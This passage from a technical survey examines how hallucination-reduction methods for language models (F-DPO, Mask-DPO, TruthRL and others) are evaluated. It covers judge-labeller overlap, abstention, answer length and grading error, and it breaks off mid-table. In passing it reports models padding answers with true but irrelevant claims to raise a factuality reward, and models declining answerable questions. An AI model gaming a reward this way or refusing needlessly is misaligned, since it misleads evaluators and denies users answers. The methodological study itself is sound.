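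In both studies, making the two changes together lowers the rate by 2 points more than the sum of their separate effects. This interaction is plausible because a new algorithm may be designed to make better use of factuality labels, but it is harder to measure than the average effects. If the four rates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 point, then each average effect has a standard error of 1 point and the interaction has one of 2 points, which is too large to distinguish a 2-point interaction from zero.

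A group that can do only one extra run should usually train the old algorithm on the factuality labels, which it already has. Early evidence suggests this combination can work well. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite hallucinated answers until no errors remained, for up to five rounds, then trained a reward model and used ordinary PPO. Hallucinations fell clearly on open-domain and biomedical questions but only slightly in specialist fields such as science.

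### F-DPO and its loss

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, from January 2026, introduced F-DPO, a version of DPO that uses factuality labels. The researchers began with Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs labeled by people and models. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as factual or hallucinated, and was told to also count vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated. A language model then rewrote some correct answers to include two or three subtle errors.

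F-DPO first uses the factuality labels to swap the answers in every pair where the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 have a factual preferred answer and a hallucinated rejected one, 15,000 have two factual answers, and 10,000 have two hallucinated answers.

The second step changes the loss. Let $f$ be 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a factual one, and let $h(y)$ again be the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. The F-DPO loss is

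$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{F\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \lambda\,(f_l - f_w)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

If both answers have the same label, $f_l - f_w$ is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. If only the rejected answer is hallucinated, the difference is 1, and $h(y_w)$ must exceed $h(y_l)$ by a margin $\lambda$ before the loss falls to DPO's starting value. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100.

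The paper does not state $\beta$, but at the common value of 0.1 the margin has a large effect. A pair's weight in training becomes $\sigma(\beta[\lambda + h(y_l) - h(y_w)])$, which starts at almost 1, compared with 0.5 in DPO. Once $h(y_w)$ exceeds $h(y_l)$ by 50, the weight is 0.007 in DPO and still 0.993 in F-DPO. The model therefore keeps learning from these pairs at almost full strength long after they would have lost their influence in DPO.

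A lower $\beta$ also makes the weight fade more slowly. With DPO at $\beta = 0.01$, the weight at the same point is 0.38. The paper reports nine values of $\lambda$ for F-DPO but no search over $\beta$ for standard DPO, so a tuned baseline might have closed part of the gap.

### What the labels contributed to F-DPO

The table shows hallucination rates on held-out prompts from the same dataset. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination.

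| Model | Before | Standard DPO | DPO on swapped pairs | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | not reported | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | not reported | 11.6% |

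Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, and F-DPO scored better than standard DPO in all seven. Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before any preference training, although the paper describes F-DPO's improvements as consistent across models.

In these results, the standard DPO models seem to have been trained on the same 45,000 pairs, including the synthetic errors, but with the answers in their original order. They therefore learned to prefer a hallucinated answer wherever Skywork's labellers had. For five models, the researchers also ran standard DPO on the swapped pairs, which have factuality labels. None of these models ended more than 0.2 points above its starting rate. The harm from standard DPO seems to come mostly from the labels rather than the loss.

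The labels contribute very different amounts in different models. Swapping the pairs accounts for 4.4 of the 7.2 points by which F-DPO beats standard DPO for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 2.2 of 21.8 points for Qwen3-8B. For Gemma-2-9B, DPO on swapped pairs did slightly better than F-DPO, so the new loss gave no further improvement.

The remaining points reflect both the algorithm and the factuality labels, because the margin depends on those labels. Without them, F-DPO is the same as DPO, so the fourth run in the two-by-two table does not exist. The paper's run of F-DPO without swapping is a poor substitute because it still uses the labels to pick out bad pairs. When the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, $f_l - f_w$ is $-1$. If the code follows the formula, such a pair has a starting weight of $\sigma(-10)$, or about 0.00005, so training practically ignores it. A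 better substitute would apply the margin to 20,000 pairs chosen at random, which would show how much of the difference comes from the stronger training signal alone.

### Mask-DPO

A long answer usually contains both true and false sentences. If its preferred answer has nine true sentences and one false one, DPO makes the false sentence more probable along with the rest. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, addressed this by applying the training signal to single sentences. The value $h(y)$ for an answer is the sum of the values $h(s)$ for its sentences, so the researchers could leave out the sentences that would teach the wrong thing:

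$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mask}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{true part of } y_w} h(s) \;-\; \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{false part of } y_l} h(s)\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

False sentences in the preferred answer and true sentences in the rejected one no longer count.

The labels came from ANAH-v2, a model trained to find hallucinated sentences. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote several answers to each of about 8,000 questions. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest share the rejected one. Gu and colleagues also trained the policy with plain DPO on the same pairs. Their other baseline was FactTune, an earlier DPO-based method for factuality, applied to the same starting model.

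The table shows the percentage of correct sentences or claims on new questions from the ANAH dataset and on biographies.

| Training | ANAH questions, judged by ANAH-v2 | ANAH questions, judged by FActScore | Biographies, judged by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| FactTune | 56.8 | 22.7 | 38.0 |
| Plain DPO on the same pairs | 68.4 | 23.4 | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 |

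Under ANAH-v2, Mask-DPO gained 28.3 points and plain DPO on the factuality-labelled pairs gained 19.3. Under FActScore, the gains were 6.1 and 4.0 points. About two thirds of the improvement therefore did not require a new loss. Masking still helped under both judges, and this comparison is better evidence for a new loss than one with DPO on general preferences would be.

Factuality labels do not guarantee an improvement, however. Gu and colleagues gave the policy a reference document when it generated the preferred answers, but not the rejected ones, so that the training pairs would again favour factual answers. The trained model's final score under ANAH-v2 was 39.4%, ten points below the untrained model's.

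### Factuality in the reward

In reinforcement learning, a researcher can keep the algorithm and change only the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. A binary reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. A ternary reward changed only the score for an abstention, to 0.

If the model answers a question twice, once wrongly and once with "I don't know", the binary reward gives both answers −1, so neither is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. The ternary reward scores the abstention above the average, so it becomes more probable.

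The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| RLHF | 39.7% | 52.7% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 39.5% | 60.3% |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 19.4% | 56.6% |

The paper's headline drop from 43.5% to 19.4% compares the method with the untrained model. The binary run is more informative. It used the new algorithm and correctness labels, yet it gave wrong answers about as often as the RLHF baseline. Without retrieved documents, it gave wrong answers 57.2% of the time, against 35.3% for RLHF. Rewarding correct answers is therefore not enough to reduce hallucination. The large reduction came from changing the reward, not GRPO, so that abstention was punished less severely than a wrong answer.

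*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes close to the full two-by-two design. Its baselines include DPO on factuality-labelled pairs, reinforcement learning with a reward for general quality, and reinforcement learning with a factuality reward. Each DPO pair consists of the two answers, out of eight samples, that differ most in factuality while differing in length by less than 10%. The length limit kept the policy from learning length instead of accuracy. A DPO run on general-quality labels for the same answers would complete the design.

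Gaps may also be smaller when the baseline already has factuality labels. *FARCA* (2026), which credits different parts of a model's reasoning separately, reports an average lead of 1.75 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 2.21 points on Llama-3.2-3B over FaithRL, the strongest factuality method tested. These numbers are not directly comparable with those for F-DPO because the benchmarks differ. Still, a lead of this size over a factuality method is better evidence about a method's algorithm than a large lead over a general-purpose baseline.

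A run can also include a factuality reward that gives the model no training signal. *KnowRL* (2025) combines rewards for format, correct final answers and factually supported reasoning. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that the format and factuality parts of this reward provided no signal on free-form prompts. The model never wrote the tags that the format part required, and the factuality part looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which the questions did not supply. In FactGRPO, another method the paper examined, the reward rose when the model added true but irrelevant claims. About two fifths of long answers contained such filler, and it was similarly common in the other methods that wrote long answers.

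Before attributing a gap between methods to factuality labels, a researcher should check that the reward tracks accuracy. One way is to have people grade a sample of training answers for accuracy and see whether the true ones received higher rewards than false ones of similar length.

### When the labeller is also the judge

If the model that labelled the training data also scores the benchmark, the policy can learn to avoid only the errors that model detects, and the benchmark will miss the rest.

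An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are false and the judge misses a quarter of them, so the measured rate is 30%. After the model is trained on the judge's labels, 30% of its answers are false, but the judge now misses half of them, so the measured rate is 15%. With an independent judge that misses a quarter of false answers both before and after training, the measured rate would fall from 30% to 22.5%. The true improvement is 10 points, but the measured improvement is 15 points with the judge that supplied the labels and 7.5 with the independent one.

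Mask-DPO's advantage over FactTune was smaller under a judge that had not labelled its training data. Gu and colleagues added FActScore as a second judge because ANAH-v2 had labelled the training pairs. FActScore is stricter and shrinks every method's gain in points, so the ratio between gains is a better comparison. Under ANAH-v2, Mask-DPO's gain over the untrained model was 3.7 times FactTune's. Under FActScore, the ratio was 1.9 on the same questions and 1.2 on biographies.

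The comparison with plain DPO hardly changed between the two judges, with Mask-DPO's gain about one and a half times plain DPO's under both. Both methods had learned from ANAH-v2's labels, so both probably had the same advantage. Using the same model as labeller and judge therefore distorts a comparison most when only one of the two methods learned from its labels, as happens with a general-purpose baseline.

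GPT-4o-mini supplied the factuality labels for F-DPO and also judged the results. Using the same model for both could favour F-DPO, even though the instructions for judging were more lenient than those for labelling. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, but ruling out an advantage would require a separate check of whether the judge misses more errors in F-DPO's answers than in DPO's.

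Some of the measured drop in hallucination may also be an increase in refusals of harmful requests. In one example from the appendix, the standard DPO model complied with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 1 point for factuality, mainly because it promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model refused and received 9 points.

On AlpacaEval, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the results are mixed. Qwen3-8B, which had the largest drop in hallucinations on the researchers' own test set, hallucinated in 1.7% of answers before training and 3.0% after F-DPO. Oddly, the untrained model had hallucinated in 42.4% of answers on the researchers' set. GPT-4o-mini rated 49% of the untrained model's answers unhelpful on that set and 4% on AlpacaEval, so much of the original problem may have come from the prompts or the form of the answers rather than missing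 knowledge.

The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA needs no judge, so it gives more independent evidence, but the researchers used it only for Qwen2.5-14B. With one correct option per question, accuracy was 50.0% before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This suggests that F-DPO's advantage is at least partly real. The paper reports no TruthfulQA result for DPO on swapped pairs, so it is unclear how much of the 11.3-point lead comes from the labels.

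An independent judge should come from a different model family than the labeller, should not have helped filter the training data or choose checkpoints, and should preferably check claims against other evidence. Reference answers also help because the judge can then rely less on its own knowledge. Wei, Yang and colleagues graded the CRAG answers with large models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the hallucination rate under the ternary reward stayed between 18.2% and 20.2%. If a paper's only judge is also the labeller, a reader can trust the comparison between methods that share those labels more than the size of the improvement.

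### When the combined effect is the right one to measure

One defense of the usual comparison is that users don't care whether the labels or the loss made a model more accurate. That defense works if the question is which whole recipe to use. A developer choosing between ordinary DPO on existing preferences and F-DPO with its labels needs to know the combined effect, so a baseline without factuality labels is fair for that choice.

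A fair comparison has to include the cost of the labels, because F-DPO needs a model to check both answers in each pair, and the same money might have bought more preference pairs for the baseline. The developer should also compare the methods on other qualities that general preference training is meant to improve, such as helpfulness.

A developer can save work by knowing where the gap comes from. With Gemma-2-9B, swapping the misordered pairs was enough, without changing the existing DPO code. With Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement on the researchers' test set required the new loss. The source of the gap also affects how long a method keeps its lead, because anyone can add factuality labels to an older algorithm and close the part of the gap that came from the labels.

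## Refusing to answer and answering briefly

A model can lower its hallucination rate without learning anything, by declining more questions or by saying less when it answers. Both changes can make a model more useful, but the hallucination rate alone doesn't show whether an alignment method made the model more knowledgeable, more cautious or just briefer.

### Correct, wrong and unanswered

On a benchmark of short questions, every response is correct, wrong or an abstention, so if the share of wrong answers falls, the share of correct answers, the share of abstentions or both must rise.

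Suppose two models know the answers to the same 40 of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Model A guesses on 50 of the other 60 questions, and model B guesses on 10.

| | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% |
| Model B | 41 | 9 | 50 | 18% |

Model A gives five times as many wrong answers as model B, although both have the same factual knowledge. Model A scores slightly higher on accuracy because a few of its extra guesses are right.

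A benchmark can combine the three shares into one score by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-p$ for a wrong answer. Model A then scores $45 - 45p$ and model B scores $41 - 9p$. The scores are equal at $p = 1/9$, and B leads at any higher penalty. A single guess is right 10% of the time, so it earns $0.1 - 0.9p$ points on average, which is also zero at $p = 1/9$.

The SimpleQA results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow this pattern. GPT-4o abstained on only 1% of the questions and Claude on 35%, so Claude gave fewer correct answers but also far fewer wrong ones. GPT-4o scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.38, and Claude scores higher above that. At a penalty of 1, both score below zero, the score of a model that never answers.

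### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Plain accuracy gives no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is then never the best choice, however unsure the model is, because only a guess can earn a point. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions a fair answer with hallucinations may still score higher than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that new hallucination benchmarks will have little effect as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

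The same incentive can distort a comparison of alignment methods. If researchers choose each method's settings by accuracy, they will tend to pick versions of the model that guess more, which may do badly on a hallucination benchmark.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct one earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

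$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 at $t = 0.5$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$. For $t = 0.75$, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering pays off from a confidence of two thirds.

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers, and so have some hallucination benchmarks, but most of those benchmarks did not state the penalty in the prompt. If the penalty is hidden, a model cannot adjust its caution to match, and the ranking depends on the size of the penalty that the benchmark's designers picked. If the prompt states the confidence threshold for answering, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting its caution.

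The rule works best for questions with a single answer. A biography with one false claim and a biography with ten would both count as wrong, unless the grading allows for degrees of error. Models with a search tool can still raise their accuracy by guessing when a search finds nothing.

### Tests of stated thresholds

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents a version of their argument and includes a test of the proposal. Moon (2026) summarizes the test in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstains.

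Moon ran a more detailed test on 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints covered four training recipes, each tested after SFT, after preference training and at release. Moon used the *Nature* version's form of the scoring rule, which gives $t$ points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ shows that this is the same rule on a different scale.

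At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. Wrong answers can then make up at most 9% of responses, whatever the models know, so one line in the prompt can produce a very low hallucination rate without any training.

The threshold itself had almost no effect. With the added line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased abstention. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which should not happen if the model's confidence stays the same.

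These failures could occur because the models misjudge how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Misjudging the probability therefore cannot fully explain the failures, at least for models of this size.

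How often a model abstains can depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an instruction used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80% and only 34.4% of the time above that. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases the researchers then tried, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. Two alignment methods may also change how a model responds to a particular phrase, so a comparison should test both policies with several wordings.

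If models mostly ignore a stated threshold, researchers can still apply penalties afterwards. A paper that reports the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions lets readers calculate the score at any penalty they choose. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) calls for benchmarks to score these three outcomes separately and to report abstention rates. It cites an index with a penalty of 1, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero by giving more correct answers than wrong ones.

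### KGHaluBench and the credit for abstaining

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about people, companies, paintings and other subjects from the Wikidata database. Each prompt asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three specific facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic filter first identified abstentions. It then counted a response as aligned if it was similar enough to a reference description of the subject, and as hallucinated if it wasn't. The three facts were checked only in aligned responses.

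| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 38.80% | 38.80% |
| Hallucinated | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Hallucinated, among questions attempted | 43.64% | 60.21% |
| Facts wrong or missing in aligned responses | 52.46% | 51.67% |
| Overall score | 28.89% | 19.54% |

Gemma's hallucination rate is almost twice Llama's, but the two models produced the same share of aligned responses and got about the same share of facts right in them. The 28.67-point gap in hallucination matches the gap in abstention.

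Counting only the questions that each model attempted narrows the gap to about 17 points. A gap remains because Llama probably declined many questions that it would have got wrong. If both models had attempted the questions they declined and got them all wrong, both would have hallucinated 61.2% of the time. Llama might have answered some of its declined questions correctly, so it may know more than Gemma, but these results do not show that it does.

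Llama's lead in the overall score also comes from abstention. The benchmark gives one point for each correct fact in an aligned response, up to three, and one point for an abstention. Without the points for abstaining, Llama would score about 18% and Gemma about 19%. Giving a third of full marks for "I don't know" is reasonable, but it changes which of these two models ranks higher.

### How training changes abstention

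Alignment training can make a model abstain more or less often, depending on what it rewards. In the TruthRL results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents in the prompt, the untrained model abstained on 7.7% of questions, the SFT model on none and the RLHF model on 7.6%. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 0.2% of questions when the reward penalized abstentions as much as wrong answers, and on 24.0% when it penalized only wrong answers. These abstention rates are calculated by subtracting the shares of correct and wrong answers from 100%.

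This last model's share of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower than in the run that penalized abstentions, and its share of correct answers was 3.7 points lower. Most of the additional answers it withheld would therefore have been wrong. This is an improvement for anyone who is better off with no answer than with a false one. But the share of correct answers fell, so the results are no evidence that the model had gained knowledge.

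Preference training can also make a model overconfident. Moon compared the probability that models gave to their chosen option on multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 9.3 points more after preference training than after SFT. A model that uses inflated confidence to decide when to abstain will abstain too rarely. The finding comes from four related recipes, whose stages differ in more than the type of training. Ravikumar also cites an earlier benchmark study in which training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, but that figure comes from only two pairs of models.

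Other methods teach a model to refuse. Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, use a judge model to score several responses to each training prompt. If all the scores stay low, the model learns to refuse, for example with "I do not know". They report fewer hallucinations and little loss in task performance. To compare such a method with DPO or RLHF, a researcher would need to know how many of the avoided hallucinations became correct answers and how many became refusals.

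Evaluators need to count safety refusals separately. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may be able to answer correctly, so its refusal is not evidence of how well it identifies questions it can't answer. Ravikumar recommends leaving such refusals to safety benchmarks.

A test with only unanswerable questions rewards any increase in abstention. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 TruthfulQA questions on which only abstaining counts as correct, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. The paper also reports a 50-question test in which an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but also made both models decline 10% of the questions they could have answered. A test without answerable questions would not have detected these unnecessary refusals.

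### Comparing models at equal coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Reporting errors only among answered questions does not correct for a difference in coverage, because a model that declines more questions tends to answer the easier ones. On KGHaluBench, GPT-5 mini declined half of the questions and the larger GPT-5 declined a tenth. About 46% of all GPT-5 mini's responses were aligned, compared with 83% of GPT-5's. Yet GPT-5 mini looks slightly more reliable when only attempted responses are counted, with a hallucination rate of 7.69% against 8.20% for GPT-5.

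Comparing error rates at equal coverage is fairer. The researcher makes each model answer every question, ranks the answers by the model's confidence, and keeps the same share of the most confident answers from each. The next table applies this to the invented models A and B, which have each learned 40 answers, and to a model C, which has learned 50 and guesses equally well. All three are most confident in the answers they have learned.

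| Share of questions answered | 40% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among answers, A and B | 0% | 18% | 50% | 54% |
| Errors among answers, C | 0% | 0% | 40% | 45% |

Models A and B now have identical results. They looked different before only because A had 90% coverage and B had 50%. Model C's extra knowledge gives it a lower error rate at every coverage above 40%.

Comparing two methods at a single coverage level can mislead when one does better at 50% and the other at 90%, because the researcher could report whichever level favours the new method. Plotting errors against coverage for all levels prevents this. Papers sometimes report only the area under this curve, but the area gives equal weight to levels that no user would choose. A medical application might need the error rate at 30% coverage, while a trivia game might need the error rate at 100%.

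The curve also depends on how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. A method can improve this ranking without adding knowledge, which lowers the curve everywhere except at 100% coverage, where the ranking makes no difference. Added knowledge should lower the curve there too. But that point can be hard to measure, because a model that has learned to abstain may keep refusing even when the prompt tells it to answer everything.

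Researchers can measure confidence in several ways, and the choice can change the result. Moon compared the questions on which each model had abstained with an equal number chosen by a confidence measure. One measure came from asking the model in a new chat whether its answer was correct. The models had given up about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than they would have by following this measure. The other measure came from asking the model, before it answered, whether it knew the answer. The models had given up about 6 fewer correct answers per 100 than they would have by following this one, but that difference could be due to chance. Such results also changed with the grader and with the handling of answers that differed between prompts. Researchers comparing two alignment methods should use the same measure for both and choose it before they see the results.

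A confidence cutoff set on one dataset may not give equal coverage on another. In Moon's study, a cutoff tuned on TriviaQA did worse on PopQA than telling the models they could reply "I abstain". Matching coverage on the benchmark itself is safer.

### Shorter answers

Shortening long answers has much the same effect as abstaining. Suppose that each object mentioned in an image description has a 5% chance of being absent from the image, independently of the others. A description with $n$ objects then contains at least one error with probability $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 22.6% for 5 objects and 46.0% for 12. A method that only shortened descriptions from 12 objects to 5 could therefore appear to halve hallucination on Object HalBench.

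The same formula gives a quick check on published results. If two models are equally likely to be wrong about each object and hallucinate in shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of their descriptions, then the numbers of objects they mention have the ratio

$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} = \frac{\ln(1-r_2)}{\ln(1-r_1)}$$

Shorter descriptions alone could explain RLAIF-V's drop from 54.5% to 10.5% only if the trained model mentioned a seventh as many objects, which seems unlikely. They could more easily explain the gap that Yu, Xu and colleagues found between training on reference answers (24.3%) and on the model's own answers (13.7%), because mentioning about half as many objects would be enough. The length of the descriptions therefore needs checking before attributing that gap to on-policy data. These estimates are rough because errors often occur together and some objects are harder to recognize than others.

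Amirloo and colleagues note that image models hallucinate more when prompted for longer captions, so a model could learn to hallucinate less by writing shorter, less useful ones. They therefore also report recall, the share of a picture's known objects that a detailed caption mentions. The table shows results for LLaVA 1.6-7B after DPO on 5,000 pairs. Helpfulness is the score on LLaVABench-in-the-Wild, a set of open-ended questions about images.

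| Training data | MMHalBench-V (0 to 6) | Recall | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 68.1% | 80.9 |
| RLHF-V | 3.35 | 64.7% | 72.1 |
| VLFeedback with inserted errors | 3.33 | 68.7% | 86.7 |
| POVID | 2.93 | 71.8% | 81.9 |

The model trained on RLHF-V hallucinates least, but it mentions fewer objects than the untrained model and is less helpful. The model trained on VLFeedback with inserted errors has almost the same hallucination score with no loss of recall, so a model can hallucinate less without leaving things out. A paper that showed only the first column would omit the clearest difference between the two datasets. Recall and the hallucination score come from different prompts, so the RLHF-V model's lower recall suggests but does not prove that its answers on MMHalBench-V also became less detailed.

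The training procedure also affects recall. With the full RLHF-V dataset, DPO gave a score of 3.26 on MMHalBench-V and a recall of 64.3%. Amirloo and colleagues kept the same prompts but had the policy generate new answers during training, and a larger model ranked them. The hallucination score was almost the same, at 3.27, but recall was 68.1%, the same as before alignment training.

Preference training often changes the length of text answers too. Summaries were longer in the study by Lee and colleagues, while SimPO produced shorter answers in the comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues. One cause is how the loss treats length. Bhatt and colleagues average the log-probability over an answer's tokens because summing it would push the model towards longer responses. A longer answer has more room for errors, so a method that lengthens answers can look worse on hallucination even when each claim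 is as reliable as before.

Reporting precision with recall shows whether a model became more accurate or just said less. Precision is the share of a model's claims that are correct. Recall is the share of a good answer's content that the model includes, so measuring it requires a list of that content, which is rarely complete. The object lists for photographs leave out colours, positions and actions, and an open question may have no list at all. A model can raise its recall by naming things that appear in most pictures. It can also inflate its precision by adding true but irrelevant claims, as some models trained for factual accuracy do.

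KGHaluBench avoids part of this problem by specifying three required facts and counting a missing fact as incorrect, so a model can't improve its score by omitting uncertain facts. However, the benchmark reports the result as a hallucination rate, although a missing fact is not a false statement. Measuring how often a model makes things up requires separate figures for wrong and missing facts.

The other common remedy is to compare answers of equal length. Researchers can ask both models for the same number of words, compare only pairs of answers with similar lengths, or estimate the effect of length statistically. An instruction about length may produce answers that users would not normally see. Comparing only pairs of similar length drops the prompts on which the models differ most. Answers of equal length can still contain different numbers of claims, so matching the number of claims may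 be better.

Matching length can also hide a benefit. Suppose a model learns to mention only the 5 objects in which it has the highest confidence, instead of all 12. Its captions are more reliable, and many users may prefer them. A developer should therefore compare the captions as users would see them, along with their recall. To test whether the model has become better at recognizing objects, a researcher can prompt it for 12 objects again and check whether the old errors return.

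## Errors in grading and errors from small samples

A gap between two hallucination rates can also come from mistakes in grading or from chance. Chance affects which questions a benchmark contains, which answers a model gives, and how each training run turns out. Adding questions reduces some of these chance errors but not systematic grading mistakes.

### How judge errors change a gap

A judge can miss a hallucination, or it can raise a false alarm by marking a sound answer as hallucinated. Let $h$ be the true hallucination rate, $s$ the share of hallucinations that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the benchmark then reports

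$$\text{observed rate} = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $s - f$, so it shrinks but the better model stays ahead. If $s$ or $f$ differs between the models, grading errors can create a gap or reverse one. In each invented case below, the judge catches 90% of hallucinations.

| True rates of A and B | False alarms for A and B | Observed rates of A and B |
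|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 5% and 5% | 30.5% and 22.0% |
| 20% and 20% | 5% and 12% | 22.0% and 27.6% |
| 22% and 20% | 5% and 12% | 23.7% and 27.6% |

In the second case, two equally accurate models appear to differ by 5.6 points. A larger benchmark would only make this false gap look more certain. In the third case, B hallucinates less than A but appears to hallucinate more.

Alignment training changes how a model writes, so a judge may wrongly flag correct answers more often for one method than for another. For example, if one method leads a model to add correct details that the reference answer lacks, a judge that relies on the reference may flag more of that model's correct answers.

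Even if a judge has the same error rates on two models' answers, it can distort the size of the difference between them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates true error rates below 25% and understates those above. If a model's hallucination rate fell from 40% to 10%, the measured rate would fall from 34% to 16%.

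### Correcting the rates with human grades

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction

$$h = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. To use the correction, people grade a random sample of each model's answers, and the judge grades the same sample. The share of the hallucinations identified by people that the judge also flagged estimates $s$, and the share of sound answers that the judge flagged estimates $f$. In the second case above, the correction gives $(22.0 - 5)/0.85 = 20\%$ for model A and $(27.6 - 12)/0.78 = 20\%$ for model B, so the false gap disappears.

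Each model needs its own human-graded sample. If a researcher measured the judge's errors on model A and applied them to model B, B's corrected rate would be 26.6%, and the false gap would grow from 5.6 to 6.6 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this can happen with real models. Two judge models graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Fiedler measured each judge's quality by $s - f$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose grades are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. One comparison with a shared correction gave high confidence that the wrong model was more accurate. The correction divides by $s - f$, so when the judge is poor, a small difference in how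 it grades the two models causes a large error in the estimated accuracy gap.

Separate corrections remove this bias but add uncertainty, because $s$ and $f$ are estimates from a limited sample. The next table shows standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically falls from its average by chance. It assumes the judge grades 1,000 answers from each model in the second case, and people and the judge both grade another 200.

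| Estimate of the hallucination rate | Standard error, A (points) | Standard error, B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | 1.3 | 1.4 |
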